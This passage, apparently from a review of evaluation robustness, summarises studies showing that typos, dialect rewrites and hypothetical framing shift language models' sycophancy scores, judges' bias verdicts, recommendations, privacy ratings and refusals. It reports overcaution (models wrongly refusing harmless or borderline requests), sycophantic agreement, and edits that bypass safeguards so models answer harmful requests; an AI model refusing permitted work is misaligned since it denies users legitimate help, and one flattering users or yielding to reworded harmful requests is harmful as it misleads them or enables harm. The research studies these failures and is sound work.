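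Some edits also change what a good answer is. If a user writes "My business plan is sound, isn't it?", a model that simply agrees may be flattering them. If the user instead writes "Suppose my business plan is sound. How fast could I grow?", accepting the premise is part of answering the question. A judge that looks only for agreement may count both answers as sycophantic.

### Many variations of a few prompts

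In mid-2026, a group on an AI safety training course spent five days testing whether rewording prompts changes the results of such tests. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 26 variations of the user prompts, some of them at several strengths. They sorted the variations into tiers, from typing errors and formatting up to changes in sentiment and framing. They expected higher tiers to have larger effects and more capable models to be less affected.

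The study used three tests: MASK for honesty, APE for attempts to persuade, and its own sycophancy test. GPT-4o gave yes-or-no verdicts on the first two, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored sycophancy from 0 to 1. Fourteen models answered each baseline prompt 20 times and each variation four times.

The results supported neither expectation. The effects showed no clear trend with model capability or depth of edit, and those that were consistent in one model did not carry over to other models or tests. Many baseline scores were close to 0 or 1.

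The main exception was hypothetical framing, which consistently raised sycophancy scores. The rise was smaller in more capable models, though the least capable Llama models account for most of that pattern. About four of the 78 combinations of variation and test would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance alone, and the group acknowledges the risk of picking out one striking result. Earlier research found that hypothetical framing can bypass models' safeguards, which makes a real effect more plausible. But the framing may also have changed what users were asking for, as in the business plan example.

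The group also compared the changes caused by the variations with the differences between repeated runs of the baseline prompt. In the sycophancy test, the variations changed almost every model's scores by more than repetition did. The evidence was weaker for MASK and APE, although most models showed the same tendency. This comparison accounts only for sampling noise, not for the effect of rewording in general.

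The main limitation is the small number of prompts. MASK and APE had two baseline prompts each, and the sycophancy test had three. If prompts vary as much as the items in the earlier standard-error example (a variance of 0.04), two prompts give a standard error of at least 14 percentage points, no matter how many times the models answer each one.

If every variation was applied to every prompt, each model gave 868 answers. That many answers could have covered 32 baseline prompts, with each prompt and each of its variations run once. The project is reasonable evidence that wording can change a sycophancy score on these prompts, but it is too small to rule out the trends the group expected or to show how much the full MASK and APE scores depend on wording.

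### Bias scores from noisy text

Models used as judges can also be sensitive to small edits. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added noise to texts that four models then judged for social bias. Each item describes two people and includes a question that may invite a stereotype. In one, two employees are working a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina.

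Llama 3.1 8B had already written 3,822 replies, one for each combination of 42 questions and 91 pairs of names. The judge decided whether each reply supported the first person, the second person or neither. The researchers treat a verdict for either person as a finding of bias and "neither" as neutral.

The noise consisted of typing errors, informal spelling (such as "u" for "you"), missing punctuation and capitals, or all three combined. The researchers tested five edit rates from 10 to 100 percent. They compared each judge's verdict on a noisy reply with its verdict on the clean version. The table shows the results when typing errors affected about 30 percent of words, the setting that Ryu and colleagues consider closest to real user text. The last column is the net change as a share of all 3,822 replies.

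| Judge | Verdicts changed | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral | Rise in share judged biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 | 6.2 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 | 2.4 points |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 | 0.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 | 0.2 points |

With Llama as the judge, typing errors alone raised the share of replies judged biased from about 45 to 51 percent. Without the errors, verdicts were split fairly evenly between neutral and biased, so a large surplus of neutral verdicts can't explain why more verdicts changed from neutral to biased than the reverse.

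At the highest rate of typing errors, the number of Llama's verdicts that changed from neutral to biased rose from 240 to 403, while GPT-5.4's rose only from 30 to 36. Missing punctuation had the smallest effect. At the 30 percent setting, it changed 4.3 percent of Llama's verdicts, compared with 10.6 percent for informal spelling. It also altered only 16 percent of tokens, compared with 25 to 29 percent for the other single types of noise, which may explain part of the difference.

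Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to understand the whole reply to call it neutral, but can call it biased from one surviving fragment. The noise may also have garbled the words that made a reply neutral, such as "we don't have any information", in which case a person might hesitate to call it neutral too. The researchers did not have people check whether the noisy replies kept their meaning, or whether the new verdicts matched a stereotype.

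There is strong evidence that noise shifts the verdicts of the two weaker judges, Llama and Qwen, from neutral to biased. The 91 versions of each question are not independent, so the researchers also counted by question, using the combined noise. For Llama, changes from neutral to biased outnumbered the reverse on 41 of the 42 questions, and the other was a tie. For Qwen, they outnumbered the reverse on 39 questions, with one question going the other way and two ties. Three other random sets of noise gave similar results for Llama.

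The paper's general conclusion that noisy text leads to systematic overestimates of bias does not hold for GPT-5.4. It changed 30 times in one direction and 24 in the other, and under the combined noise it changed from neutral to biased 28 times and from biased to neutral 38 times. Both differences are consistent with chance. Some of these changes may also be sampling noise, since the paper describes only the three open models as always choosing the most probable token.

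The results also don't support the claim that the types of noise compound each other. At the 30 percent setting, the three types separately changed 10.7, 10.6 and 4.3 percent of Llama's verdicts. Combined, they changed 12.3 percent, which is more than any single type but less than half the sum of the three.

Among the seven kinds of bias, religion and disability had the most changes from neutral to biased (102 and 101 across the four judges), and gender had the fewest (39). But each kind has only six questions, so the ranking may partly reflect the questions chosen.

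Another condition kept the informal spelling and was meant to change only the endings, replacing those such as "lol" with particles from other varieties of English, such as "lah" from Singapore. This changed 12.0 percent of Llama's verdicts, compared with 10.6 percent for the original endings. Ryu and colleagues conclude that the choice of ending hardly matters. But the frequency also differed, because the particles appeared after every sentence and the original endings only at the chosen edit rate. Using both equally often would have isolated the effect of the choice of ending.

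### Film tips and privacy ratings

Edits can also change a model's advice on questions that have no single right answer. *PARSE* (Lacalamita, 2026), a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, tested this with film recommendations and privacy judgments from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and a DeepSeek model (7 billion).

In the film task, 200 prompts described a user's mood and tastes and asked for ten titles. A program changed the grammar, for example by dropping "the", or added one of six kinds of typing error. Lacalamita ran every baseline prompt ten times at temperature 0. The lists still varied between runs, with an average overlap of 0.90 to 0.95 depending on the model (1 would mean identical lists).

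Typing errors moved the recommendations towards better-known films. When the program added and removed spaces, the typical film Llama recommended had about five times as many votes on the film site IMDb, and the average rating of its films rose by 0.63 points. This average typically varied by only 0.02 points between repeats of the same prompt. The average rating of GPT-4o-mini's films did not change significantly, but those films had about 16 percent more votes.

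Lacalamita suggests that models default to popular titles when noise obscures the user's preferences. This may be a sensible response to an unclear request, but popular titles can conflict with what the user asked for. For example, one baseline prompt rules out "over-marketed fluff".

Grammar changes had little effect on ratings. Lacalamita describes most of these effects as no larger than the variation between repeats, but this compares an average over 200 prompts with the variation of a single prompt. Random variation largely cancels out in an average, so a small average effect could still be real.

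The privacy task used 1,411 questions about sharing student information, such as whether classmates may tell a librarian about a student's attendance. The models rated each case from 1 (strongly unacceptable) to 5 (strongly acceptable). GPT-4o-mini also rewrote the questions in several varieties of English. The table shows the average change in rating and how often Llama's reply contained no usable rating. It omits DeepSeek because 85 percent of that model's replies to the baseline prompts were unusable.

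| Edit | Rating change, GPT-4o-mini | Rating change, Llama 3.2 | Unusable replies, Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" removed | −0.01 | +0.04 | 0% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | −0.01 | −0.60 | 0.5% |
| Spaces added or removed | −0.40 | −2.13 | 40% |
| African American English | −0.67 | −1.40 | 0.6% |
| Gen Z slang | −0.51 | −1.43 | 5% |
| Indian English | +0.23 | +0.35 | 0.6% |

Lacalamita concludes that models become more cautious when the text departs from standard English. Random answers could produce some of this pattern. A model that chose ratings at random would average 3, so if most of its baseline ratings were 4 or 5, its average would fall without any increase in caution. Random answers can lower an average by at most two points, from 5 to 3, so they can't fully explain Llama's drop of 2.13, but they could explain the smaller drops in GPT-4o-mini.

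Some of the rewrites also changed the meaning of the question. In one Gen Z version, sharing a student's attendance record became "spill the tea", which usually means to gossip. A model that rates this version as less acceptable may be responding to the mention of gossip rather than the dialect. GPT-4o-mini wrote these versions, so they don't show how the models would treat people who speak that way, a limitation that Lacalamita acknowledges.

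The thesis also claims that the effects grow with the intensity of the edits, but it didn't vary the intensity of any single kind of edit. Most kinds of typing error affected about 60 percent of the characters in 15 percent of words, while one kind scrambled every word of four or more letters, so the comparison can't separate the amount of change from the type of change. In the privacy task, GPT-4o-mini changed 7 percent of its ratings after a minor grammatical edit. Some of those changes may be sampling noise, because the baseline prompts weren't repeated to check how much the ratings vary without an edit.

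### When an edit triggers or removes a refusal

Many of Llama's unusable replies in the privacy task were refusals. The model treated noisy questions about whether sharing information was acceptable as requests to take part in a privacy violation. Adding typing errors made 19 percent of its replies to the standard questions unusable, and 45 percent of its replies to the versions in African American English. On 625 of the 1,411 questions, Llama gave a rating for the dialect version but refused after typing errors were added. A study that discards unusable replies would miss this change in safety behaviour.

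Small edits can also change how models respond to harmful requests. Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, tested several open models on such requests with typing errors and paraphrases. Some edits turned a safe response into an unsafe one, while others turned an unsafe response into a refusal. As with accuracy, the overall refusal rate can stay the same when individual responses change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

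Harmless requests need a separate test, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful ones. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) groups harmless requests into clusters of paraphrases and measures how the tokens of a refused wording differ from those of similar wordings the model accepted. The clusters show whether a model refuses one wording of a request and accepts another. An overall refusal rate doesn't show this, because a high rate may come from a model that consistently refuses certain topics.

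The test keeps only paraphrases that differ more than slightly from the original and that automatic safety classifiers give a combined score from 0.30 to 0.70, the middle of their range. It therefore concentrates on borderline wordings, where inconsistent refusals are more likely, so its results don't measure the rate of wrongful refusals in everyday use.

A model should sometimes change its response when one detail of a request changes. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests this with pairs of prompts that name the same event or institution. The harmless prompt asks for a factual explanation, and the harmful one asks the model to advocate or persuade. Keeping the name the same controls for topic. A model that refuses whenever a prompt contains a sensitive name will refuse both, and one that doesn't distinguish explaining from advocating may answer both.

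The study also puts alarming words in harmless contexts, such as "shoot" in a competitive game or "morphine" in academic chemistry. A refusal in these cases suggests that the model reacted to the word rather than the request. Because prompts can differ in length, the researchers compared refusal rates within four ranges of prompt length.

They then trained models on pairs that differ in the requested behaviour. This sharply reduced wrongful refusals of harmless prompts close to the boundary, with or without another component of the training method. Refusals stayed high on a companion test set, which apparently contains requests that should be refused. This matters because a model that had become more willing to answer everything would also have made fewer wrongful refusals.

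Changing the requested behaviour usually changes several words, so part of the difference between a model's responses to the two prompts in a pair could still come from wording. Testing a matched paraphrase of the harmless prompt would show how often rewording alone leads to a refusal.
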